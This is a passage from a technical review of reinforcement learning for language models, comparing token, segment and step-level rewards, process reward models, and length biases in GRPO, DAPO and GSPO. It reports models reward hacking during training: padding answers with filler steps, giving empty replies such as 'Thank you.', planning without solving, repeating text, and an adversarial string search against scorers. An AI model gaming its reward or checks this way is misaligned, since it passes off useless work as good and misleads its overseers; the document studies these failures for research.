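The longest and shortest answers here differ by 871 characters, compared with 686 across the four action definitions. Giving the reward only once produces results like those of the sentence run, with a high raw win rate, a low length-controlled win rate and very long answers, even though the segments are the same as in the best run.

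Repeating the reward changes the objective, because a twenty-token segment then counts twenty times. Giving the reward once and splitting it evenly produce the same total but train different models, because an even split gives part of the reward before the segment's later tokens are generated, so those tokens lose some of the credit or blame. Yin and colleagues offer a more practical explanation. Long responses in training often contained a few very negative segments, and the zeros on other tokens diluted that signal while repetition amplified it.

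The choice of normaliser affected quality even more. Without normalisation, with one mean for all segments, or with statistics from final segments only, the length-controlled rate fell to 17–20%, about where the model started, and answers grew to 2,420–2,551 characters. If the position-based normaliser suited the sentence rewards less well than the segment rewards, that alone could explain the sentence run's long answers.

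### Two more models

Yin and colleagues also tested three of the four definitions on Phi3.1-mini and Llama-3-8B, starting from versions trained only on example answers. The average response lengths on AlpacaEval 2.0, in characters, were as follows.

| Model | Before training | Whole response | Token | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini | 1,473 | 2,164 | 1,940 | 2,257 |
| Phi3.1-mini | 1,271 | 1,542 | 1,687 | 1,795 |
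| Llama-3-8B | 1,221 | 2,218 | 1,744 | 2,264 |

Finer actions do not consistently make answers longer or shorter. Compared with whole-response training, token-level training made answers 9% longer on Phi3.1-mini and 21% shorter on Llama-3-8B. On Arena-Hard, however, the token-trained Llama wrote longer answers than the whole-response version, with 622 tokens per answer compared with 513.

Segments beat whole responses more consistently, raising the length-controlled win rate by 4.0 points on Phi3-mini, 6.8 on Phi3.1-mini and 3.9 on Llama-3-8B. This is good evidence that the full segment method works better on this benchmark, but the method also includes a new reward model, a new normaliser and a way of spreading rewards. The segment and token runs also used a slightly looser limit on changes to the value function than the whole-response runs, 0.25 rather than 0.2.

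Length is an indirect sign of hacking, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needed, and a flattering or falsely confident answer can exploit a reward model without being long. A clearer test is whether quality improves without the extra length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a similar test for GRPO with a learned reward. Ordinary training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescaled the rewards raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with 1,178 tokens per answer, so most of the text added by ordinary training was probably unnecessary.

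### Scoring a repeated sentence

Yin and colleagues also compared how the token and segment reward models score a repetitive answer from PPO training. When asked what causes earthquakes, the language model gave a reasonable explanation and then repeated its last sentence several times. The segment reward model gave the repeated sentences consistently low scores, but the token reward model still gave high scores to some tokens in them, even on the second repeat.

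They attribute the difference to segments carrying more complete meaning than tokens. A token may be a fragment of a word, and its value can depend on later words that the reward model has not yet processed when it scores the token. A segment is more likely to be a complete phrase that the model can detect as a repeat.

This is the paper's most direct link between the unit of reward and a specific exploit. If the token scores in a repeated sentence add up to more than zero after normalisation, a model can raise its return by repeating it again. But a few high-scoring tokens do not show that the total is positive, and Yin and colleagues give only one example of a repetitive answer, with its scores shown as colours rather than numbers. The token-trained Phi3-mini also wrote the shortest answers of the four main runs, which suggests that padding by repetition was not widespread.

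### Keeping the reward model fixed

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) allows a cleaner comparison by grouping tokens into macro actions of $n$ tokens each while the same kind of reward model scores the finished response. PPO then uses one value estimate and one importance ratio per group, so the experiment changes the unit of the update. At $n = 1$ the method is ordinary token-level PPO, and at $n = \infty$ the whole response is one action.

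On the summarisation dataset TL;DR, Chai and colleagues found that every action length $n$ they tried above one token gave a higher proxy reward than single tokens, and that treating the whole response as one action gave the highest. However, GPT-4 rated the summaries from $n = 5$ best for relevance, coherence and consistency taken together. This mismatch is what one would expect from mild over-optimisation, but Chai and colleagues instead suggest that very large actions sacrifice fine control.

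The evidence does not show which of these explanations is correct. The main GPT-4 and human evaluations used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on 58% of comparisons for the 2-billion-parameter model, less often than the reward model did. With $n = 5$, people preferred the macro-action summaries to the token-level ones 74% of the time at that size, so most of the higher reward there seems to reflect real improvement.

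Training speed also complicates the comparison. The macro-action model reached in 1,700 updates the same reward that token-level PPO reached in 3,700. After equal numbers of updates, the macro-action model has therefore optimized further against the reward model, including its flaws. A fair test of whether the action unit affects hacking would compare the runs at the same reward or the same distance from the reference model. Chai and colleagues were studying efficiency and did not make that comparison.

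*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used the same reward model in two runs and varied only when the rewards arrived. The model learns to rewrite a rejected response into the preferred one and to copy a preferred response unchanged. During PPO, tokens that match the reward model's output earn +1 until the first mismatch. After that, mismatches earn −1 and matches earn 0. One run gave these scores token by token, and the other gave their sum at the end.

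For dialogue summaries, giving the reward per token or as one total made little difference to length. The 2-billion-parameter model's summaries had an average length of 149 with token rewards and 145 with one total, close to the starting length of 147. With PPO and a conventional reward model, the average reached 162. That reward model appears to have picked up a bias towards length from the training data, in which 61% of the preferred summaries were the longer ones.

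The result was different for refusals. A model trained for safety can score well by declining to answer, which makes it less useful. Zhou and colleagues measured this with a separate helpfulness score.

| Training | Helpfulness, 2B model | Helpfulness, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −3.45 | −2.65 |
| Conventional reward model | −9.57 | −12.23 |
| New reward model, one total | −9.16 | −8.22 |
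| New reward model, token rewards | −4.14 | −4.03 |

Token rewards preserved much more helpfulness than the same scores given as one total, and GPT-4 also judged the resulting models safer. This is the strongest sign in these studies that the placement of rewards can affect a particular exploit, but it is not conclusive. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, not a count of refusals, and the two versions differed by less than 0.1 points out of 10 on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation.

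In this experiment, the reward model reads the whole response before it scores the first token, so the equivalence between token rewards and a single total does not strictly hold. The average update can change even though the total stays the same, as with the SHAP rewards of Koo and colleagues.

### Noise, instability and hacking

Most later work argues for intermediate units on the grounds of noise. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, cut a response wherever the token reward jumps, then leave out of the update any segment whose score disagrees with that of the whole response. A poor passage in a good answer therefore gets no reinforcement. Their total error for $K$ segments, added up over the tokens $i$ of a response, amounts to

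$$\sum_{i}\big(v_i - u_{k(i)}\big)^2 + K\eta^2$$

Here $v_i$ is the token's own value and $u_{k(i)}$ is the score of the segment that contains it. The first term is the error from giving every token in a segment the same score, and it shrinks as segments get shorter. The second term is random noise, which has variance $\eta^2$ per segment and grows with the number of segments. Segments of intermediate length can balance the two.

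But the flaws a model can exploit are usually systematic. If the reward model always overrates a certain phrase, finer segments will pick out that phrase more precisely, and the mask will leave it in place in any high-scoring answer. Li and colleagues measured win rates and benchmark accuracy but did not test for hacking. The method raised PPO's average benchmark accuracy from 79.2% to 80.4%.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) scores a sentence by how much the reward model's output changes between its start and its end. If these differences were simply added, the intermediate outputs would cancel, as potentials do in reward shaping, and a repeated sentence would gain reward only if it raised the output. The method combines the sentence scores with learned attention weights, so this cancellation is not guaranteed. It beat whole-response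 reward models by 2.7% on RewardBench, but that benchmark tests agreement with preference labels and does not show how reliable the scores remain once a model is trained to maximise them.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that giving a single reward at the end of a response increases the risk of reward hacking when the value function is poor. Nearly all tokens in the response then get advantages of the same sign, so a few patterns with a large influence on the reward model can dominate the update. Their method keeps the reward model fixed and divides its score among sentences. It estimates each sentence's influence by deleting single words from it and recording how the score changes. A bargaining formula turns these influences into shares that add up to the original reward, and a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

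The implementation addresses only part of the argument. It multiplies the advantage of the whole response by a positive, bounded weight for each token:

$$A_t = A^{\text{(seq)}}\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t/\bar{w})\big]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar{w}$ is the average share and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. Every token's advantage in an answer still has the same sign, so a bad sentence in a high-scoring answer is reinforced less but never penalized. The shares also depend on how much each sentence influences the reward model's score. In the simplest case, where the sentences' influences do not overlap, a sentence's share is proportional to the size of its influence, so a sentence that exploits a flaw in the reward model could receive more credit than the others.

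Early in training, the policy objective changed by an average of 0.0010 from one step to the next under the new method, compared with 0.0113 under standard preference training. Late in training, the new method had moved the policy about 60% further from the reference model than standard training had, and it reached a higher reward. GPT-4o-mini preferred the new method's answers in 53% of comparisons and the standard method's in 36.5%, so the extra reward did not come only from exploits that this judge could notice.

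At a higher learning rate, two methods that assign credit to single tokens became unstable, and their training reward fell below zero while they kept drifting from the reference model. Chen and colleagues interpret this as amplified noise. Unlike reward hacking, this optimisation failure lowered the training reward. The researchers also acknowledge that if the reward model gives high scores to undesirable responses, dividing those scores among sentences and tokens can still pass the error on to the policy.

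## Paying for each reasoning step

In preference training, the scores for segments and sentences have to come from labels on whole responses. In mathematics, people or programs can label each step directly, because a step is usually right or wrong. A process reward model learns from these labels to score each step of an answer. How a language model exploits those scores depends on both the scorer and how training combines the scores.

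### From step labels to rewards

The training data consist of questions, partial solutions and a label $y_k$, which is 1 if step $k$ is correct and 0 if it is not. The scorer outputs a probability $r_k$ that the step is correct, and training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-y_k \log r_k - (1-y_k)\log(1-r_k)$$

PRM800K, a widely used dataset, contains human labels for individual reasoning steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated step labels automatically. A 7-billion-parameter model tried to finish the solution eight times from each step, and they labeled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This is cheaper than human labeling, but it tests whether the problem is still solvable after the step, not whether the step helped. An empty step would often pass, because it leaves the problem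 as solvable as it was before.

During reinforcement learning, each step's score becomes a reward at the end of that step. Gao and colleagues also gave a reward of 5 for a correct final answer. Leaving out the KL penalty, the return for step $k$ of an answer with $K$ steps is

$$G_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} r_j + 5C$$

where $C$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. PPO still treats tokens as the actions, so "step-level" describes the rewards here and not the unit of the update.

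Rewarding each step also requires a rule for where steps end. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) starts a new step at every blank line. The language model writes the blank lines, so it can change the number of steps in its answer without changing the content. It has no such control over token boundaries.

### Sum, minimum and mean

Suppose a good solution has four sound steps that score 0.5 each, and a useless one has ten filler steps that score 0.3 each. A third solution has a single empty step, which the scorer mistakenly gives 0.9.

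| Answer | Sum | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten filler steps | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One empty step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sum ranks the filler above the good solution, even though every filler step scores lower than every sound one. Using the minimum or the mean fixes this, but either one ranks the empty step above the good solution, which the sum does not.

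Padding can still raise the mean if the added steps score well. Adding four filler steps at 0.9 each to the good solution raises its mean from 0.5 to 0.7. Extra steps cannot raise the minimum if the earlier scores stay the same, but they can lower it, so using the minimum favours answers with few steps. If the scorer wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound steps, a sound one-step answer has a 95% chance of containing no such error, while a sound ten-step answer has only about a 60% chance.

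### Padding with filler

Gao and colleagues tested summed step scores with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, starting from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. During training, answers grew much longer and had many more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model began with headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 though they contained no mathematics. It then wrote steps containing only a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still raised the return because every score was positive. The answer's return was 146.42, so it must have had well over a hundred steps, since no step can score more than 1.

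The reward for a correct final answer applied to every problem but did not prevent this. Twenty-five filler steps at 0.2 each add up to 5, the same reward as a correct answer, and filler is easier to produce.

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, the four sound steps in the example total 0 and the ten filler steps total −2. No step can get a positive reward, so padding never raises the total. But the empty step also gets 0, so only the final-answer reward distinguishes it from the good solution.

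Their other fix, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's own score. It gives the last step no process reward and leaves the score of the second-to-last step as it is. The later scores then cancel, and the return for any step before the last becomes

$$G_k = r_k + 5C$$

Delta therefore shortens the optimisation horizon for process rewards to a single step, while credit for the final answer still reaches every step. With ten filler steps, the opening step now has a return of 0.3 plus any final-answer reward, and adding more filler steps does not change the 0.3. A step's own score still affects its return, so Delta is not potential-based shaping, despite the cancellation.

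The formula leaves a weaker incentive to keep writing, because a step that continues the answer receives its own score and the final step receives no process reward. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive because the clipped scores are never positive.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 |
| Final answer only | 30.58 |
| Final answer and summed step scores | 11.16 |
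| Final answer and normalised step scores | 12.36 |
| Final answer and Clip | 30.30 |
| Final answer and Delta | 30.68 |
| Final answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The figure for summed scores is from the end of the first of five passes through the data, after which accuracy fell further. Normalising the scores only delayed the problem, since accuracy was still 29.66% after two passes.

Clip and Delta together removed the harm but gave little or no gain over rewarding only final answers. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the difference in MATH accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points.

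Gao and colleagues also tested two older remedies on artificial solutions. One averages the step scores, and the other subtracts a penalty for each step. Under either remedy, a copy of a solution with its last sentence repeated enough times could still score higher than the original.

### PURE and the weakest step

When a process reward model picks the best of several finished answers, researchers often rank them by their lowest-scoring step, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Cheng and colleagues brought this rule into training with a method called PURE. If step $w$ has the lowest score in an answer with $n$ steps, the return for step $t$ is

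$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the lowest-scoring one receives that step's score as its reward, because those steps led to it. Later steps receive no reward because they cannot change the lowest score.

In practice, PURE uses a soft version that fits into ordinary training code. It replaces each score with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

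and adds up the new scores as usual. Low scores get most of the weight, and a smaller temperature $T$ brings the total closer to the true minimum. At $T = 0.1$, the value used in the main runs, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 become about 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002. The first two steps then have returns of about 0.20, and the third has almost none.

Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It averaged 57.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution. The previous best listed result was 56.5. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems with three kinds of reward: step scores alone, true final answers for every problem, or step scores plus true answers for a randomly chosen tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

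| Model | Before training | Step scores | True answers | Step scores and 10% true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combination did best on all three models, but the lead that produced its top score of 53.3 is fragile. Almost all of the four-point gain over step scores alone came from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 0.6 points. The table also uses the best saved checkpoint from each run, so it would not show any exploitation of the scorer that began later.

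With summed scores, training collapsed around step 25, with or without true answers. By step 80, the average score had fallen to about 30, below the starting model's 39.5. With the minimum instead of the sum, and with step scores alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained stably until about step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The run that added true answers for a tenth of the problems stayed stable.

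This comparison isolates the cause better than most because it changed the rule for combining the scores while keeping the same model, problems, scorer and action unit. But this also changed the size of the rewards. In one example from the paper, the summed returns run from −1.24 to 2.54, while the softened ones lie between −0.32 and −0.05. Larger step rewards have more weight relative to the KL penalty and the reward of 1 for a correct answer, which may have contributed to the early collapse. A run with scaled-down sums would test this.

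### Three exploits and a later collapse

When step scores were summed, Cheng and colleagues saw models describe how to solve a problem without solving it. In the same example, three planning steps score 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and the six solution steps after them score 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Summing gives the planning steps positive returns, but the solution step that scored 0.90 gets a return of −0.17 because of the mistakes after it. Training therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely. An answer that stopped after the plan would total 2.71, more than the whole attempt's 2.54.

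Gao and colleagues also summed the scores, but their model padded its answers instead of stopping early. As with segment rewards, the difference probably comes from where the scorer sets zero. Gao and colleagues' scorer gave even useless steps a positive score, so padding raised the total, whereas Cheng and colleagues' scorer gave wrong steps negative scores, so it was safer to skip the hard part.

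With the minimum, training lowers the probability of all nine steps in this flawed attempt, including the plan. But if the model happened to write only the three planning steps, their minimum would be 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the full attempt. The model therefore still has an incentive to avoid risky steps, which it could discover by chance.

In another exploit, the model wrote its whole solution as a single step. Cheng and colleagues traced this to a baseline that subtracted the other answers' average score per step once for every step in the answer. Suppose that average is 0.1, and a ten-step answer and a one-step answer each have a total process reward of 0.5. The ten-step answer starts with an advantage of 0.5 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.5, while the one-step answer starts with 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. This baseline distorts the average update because the total it subtracts depends on how many steps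 the model writes.

The model responded by leaving out blank lines. In one case, it had to find the length of a median in a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32. It wrote a long derivation as a single step and got $\sqrt{545}$, about 23.3, instead of the correct 30. Cheng and colleagues avoided this bias by spreading the baseline over token positions and dividing by the maximum answer length, which is the same for every answer.

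The most common exploit with step scores alone was an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." This is the single-step case from the worked example. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the scorer's architecture, which processes text from left to right. The scorer has no information about what follows a step, so it cannot lower the step's score for ending the answer. They regard the exploit as inevitable with current scorers, and suggest either adding true answers or using generative process reward models, which write out an evaluation before giving a score.

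Even a scorer that sees the end of the answer could approve "Thank you." if it checks only for mistakes, because the phrase contains no mathematical error. It would also need to penalise an answer for failing to make progress.

Cheng and colleagues saw a different failure when they doubled the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B and kept true answers for a tenth of the problems. Until step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, but this did no lasting harm. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive answers began to pass the check because their final result was right, and training collapsed by step 365.

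The researchers gave these answers a reward of 0, but it hardly helped. Their detector looked for exact repeats, and the model learned to repeat itself in different words. The checker had a flaw that training reinforced, but the model did not successfully hack the reward, because both rewards and accuracy dropped sharply in the collapse.

### Faster learning and the case against

The main argument for step rewards is that they speed up training. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as runs with true answers alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. A higher learning rate does not explain this, since the run with step scores alone used a rate half as high.

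Counting only training steps overstates the reduction in total work, because the scorer first had to be trained on human step labels and then had to evaluate every answer during training. The gain may come from the extra information in those labels rather than from the division into steps.

DeepSeek decided against process rewards for its reasoning model R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, lists the company's reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. A learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking," and having to retrain it complicates the whole process.

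R1 instead learned reasoning mainly from rewards set by fixed rules that check the answer and its format. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1* that rewards from a model become easier to exploit as training continues. For tasks without a reliable rule, such as writing, they used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

Their first two objections apply less to school mathematics than to open-ended reasoning, where a useful step may be a guess that the model later abandons. A third option is to estimate step rewards from sampled completions, without a learned scorer. Sullivan and Koller say these rewards are less open to hacking, and attribute the limited use of learned scorers in reinforcement learning to hacking and the cost of step labels. Summing the sampled rewards can still favour a worse answer.

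### The same exploits with other scorers

Hacking is not inevitable. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) repeated PURE's experiments with two new scorers and three random seeds per setting. Both scorers started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and used the solutions in PRM800K. One learned from the human labels, while the other, uPRM, learned from a language model's own judgments instead. To estimate how plausible each possible position of the first error was, the researchers put a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the suspect one, then used the probabilities that the language model gave to those signs.

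| Model in training | Scorer with human labels | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked in under 50 steps | No hacking in 532 steps |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred steps | No hacking in 532 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked around step 30 | Hacked around step 100 |

The exploits also differed. With the human-labelled scorer, the models ended up writing empty or extremely short replies, which received a process reward of about 0.65. With uPRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped. For example, when asked to solve $|2n-7| = 3$ and add up the solutions, it wrote only that $2n - 7$ must be 3 or −3, and uPRM scored this 0.99.

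Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third scorer the same way as the human-labelled one, but on labels from uPRM. The empty replies disappeared, and Qwen2.5-7B instead wrote complete solutions as one long step. This suggests that the labels determined the type of exploit more than the training method did. It also weakens the architectural explanation for empty replies, because all three scorers processed text from left to right and only one rewarded such replies.

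The biased baseline is unlikely to have caused the one-step answers, because Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE's code and recommended settings, and Cheng and colleagues had already replaced that baseline. Another possible cause is the use of the minimum step score, since each additional step is another chance of a low score. Writing even a complete answer as one long step avoids that risk.

True answers protected less against exploitation than in the original experiments. Adding them for a tenth of the problems did not stop any of the three models from exploiting the human-labelled scorer, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started exploiting it earlier than it had without them. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that using more true answers, or weighting them differently, might help. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on uPRM's step scores alone gave an average accuracy on three benchmarks about 4 points higher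 than training it on true answers, so a scorer that is hard to exploit can still speed up or improve learning.

Better error detection did not guarantee a more robust scorer. On ProcessBench, uPRM averaged about 48, compared with 57.5 for Cheng and colleagues' scorer. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B exploited Cheng and colleagues' scorer by training step 270 and did not exploit uPRM in 532 steps. The comparison is loose because the two scorers differ in size and training.

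Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found a similar empty reply with another scorer. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with step scores as the only reward. In one run, the reward was the minimum step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is designed to detect the first wrong step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

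Another run rewarded the model using only the last-step score from a Skywork scorer, which estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Tiwari and colleagues then reworded its answers to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The original model's answers averaged 0.246, so wording accounted for about 43% of the increase.

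The two runs differed in the scorer's size, its training goal and the rule for combining scores, so they do not show which of these produced the different exploits. The training goal is a plausible cause, because an opening sentence contains no error but also does little to make a correct answer more likely. The problems were also very hard for such a small model, so it had few correct answers to learn from and exploits were relatively easy to find.

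Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the small Skywork scorer's average from 0.237 to 0.954. The search failed against the Qwen scorer, which used the minimum step score, and the average fell from 0.658 to 0.437. A larger Skywork scorer also mostly resisted the attack without using the minimum, so the minimum may not fully explain the Qwen result. But that result is consistent with how the minimum works, since added text does not help unless it changes the score of the worst step. Reinforcement learning, unlike the search, could leave out the worst step.

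## Response length: averaging, clipping and the end of the episode

Summing step scores can reward a model for padding its answers or cutting them short. Length can also change when the reward doesn't depend on it. The cause may be how the training code averages the loss, which answers it clips, or how it handles answers that reach the length limit.

### Dividing by length

GRPO usually averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers, so each token in an answer with $T$ tokens and advantage $A$ gets a weight of $A/T$. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 when it has 1,000. This has the same effect as shrinking the whole answer's advantage to $A/T$. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less than short ones, and long right answers are rewarded less, even though the checker scores only correctness.

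Suppose a model has made a mistake from which it never recovers. Its reward will be 0 whether it stops at 100 tokens or continues to 1,000, but if the loss is averaged over the response's length, continuing makes the penalty on each token ten times smaller. Training therefore makes the model more likely to keep writing. After a correct result, the same averaging favours stopping soon.

These two effects can cancel. If short and long answers to a question are right equally often, the rewards and penalties balance on average at each length. Length drifts when the text so far predicts whether the answer will be right, because the model can then learn to stop in one case and continue in the other. It also drifts when the update leaves out more wrong answers than right ones.

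In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a fix called Dr. GRPO. It divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of each answer's own length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. In a group of eight, the division multiplies the centred rewards by about 3 if one answer is right and by 2 if four are.

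The training recipe in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pools the tokens of all answers in a group and gives each token the same weight. The table applies the three rules to two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1.

| Rule | Each token of a 100-token answer | Each token of a 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the answer's own length (GRPO) | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Divide by a constant, here 1,000 (Dr. GRPO) | −0.001 | −0.001 |
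| Divide by the total of 1,100 tokens (DAPO) | −0.00091 | −0.00091 |

Both fixes treat tokens in short and long answers alike within a group. Under DAPO's rule, a token's weight still depends somewhat on answer length across questions, because the rule divides by the group's total token count, which is larger when the answers are long.

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after it levelled off. On five benchmarks, the two methods had similar accuracy, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. The methods differ in both the division by length and the division by standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length, but the extra length in GRPO's wrong answers is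 what would be expected from it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the loss may explain part of the growth. They also found that the base model produced phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning.

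Several teams that reproduced the growth in response length had used PPO, whose formula contains no division by length. But Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them did divide by length. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division does no harm.

The bias does not explain every difference between training on right and wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong ones, and found the same accuracy trends with standard GRPO as with the unbiased version.

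Yu and colleagues changed the average for a different reason. They found that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words, which GRPO penalised too weakly because each token in a long answer had so little weight. For the same reason, the model learned little from good long answers. Pooling the tokens slowed the growth in length and entropy. It raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%, but they kept it because it made training more stable.

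### What GRPO and GSPO clip

GRPO computes an importance ratio for each token, while GSPO computes one for the whole answer:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}, \qquad s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the answer. GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the exponent $1/T$, changes to a few tokens could change the ratio greatly, and answers of different lengths would need different clipping limits.

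*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) let GRPO's token ratios fall by 0.2 or rise by 0.27 before clipping. The limits for GSPO were 0.0003 and 0.0004, because an average over many tokens moves much less than a single token's ratio. The table shows how each method treats a correct answer of 1,000 tokens.

| Change since sampling | GRPO | GSPO's ratio | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
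| One token becomes 40% likelier | Clips that token | 1.00034 | Keeps the answer |
| One token becomes 50% likelier | Clips that token | 1.00041 | Clips the whole answer |
| Every token becomes 0.1% likelier | Keeps every token | 1.001 | Clips the whole answer |
| One token doubles in probability, another halves | Clips the doubled token | 1 | Keeps the answer |

GSPO's clipping also depends on length. A 50% rise in one token's probability is enough to remove a 1,000-token answer from the update, but not a 2,000-token one. The upper limit lets the probability of a whole answer rise by 4% if the answer has 100 tokens, and to about 55 times its previous value if it has 10,000.

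Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO's importance ratios are unsound. Such a ratio corrects for a change in the model only on average over many samples, but GRPO has just one sampled token for each position in each answer. They say the resulting noise builds up over long answers and can cause training to collapse irreversibly. They propose that when the reward applies to the whole answer, the ratio and the clipping should too.

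The problem was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 10% of the experts used for the same answer changed after each update, so token probabilities jumped. GRPO trained properly only when the researchers forced the new model to reuse the old model's choice of experts. GSPO did not need this workaround. It also reached higher accuracy than GRPO with the same computing power, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

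The Qwen team used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in several stages, uses GSPO at every stage because token ratios are noisy over long episodes.

### The ratio or the clipping?

GSPO changes both an answer's weight and the rule for leaving it out. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two changes in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* by training the same kind of mixture-of-experts model on math problems with two versions of GSPO. Both versions clipped whole answers, but only one multiplied the update by the importance ratio. The learning curves mostly overlapped.

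The small limits help explain why. In this experiment, a right answer stayed in the update only if its ratio was at most 1.0008, and a wrong one only if its ratio was at least 0.9994. Ratios could move further in the other direction, but each was an average over hundreds of tokens, so they probably stayed close to 1 and multiplying by them changed little.

Yao and colleagues call the GSPO test preliminary, but they found the same pattern with token ratios, where the limits are much wider. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned almost equally well with and without the ratios, as long as clipping stayed at 0.2. Training collapsed without clipping. Widening the limits to let the ratio fall by 0.6 or rise by 2.0 sped up learning without making it unstable, except when the model trained only on answers written by its starting version.

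These results weaken the argument that GSPO works because its ratio has the same unit as the reward. The important factor seems to be which answers or tokens the clipping removes. That can affect which behaviours a model learns, including exploits, but neither experiment tested for reward hacking.

### Length bias in GSPO

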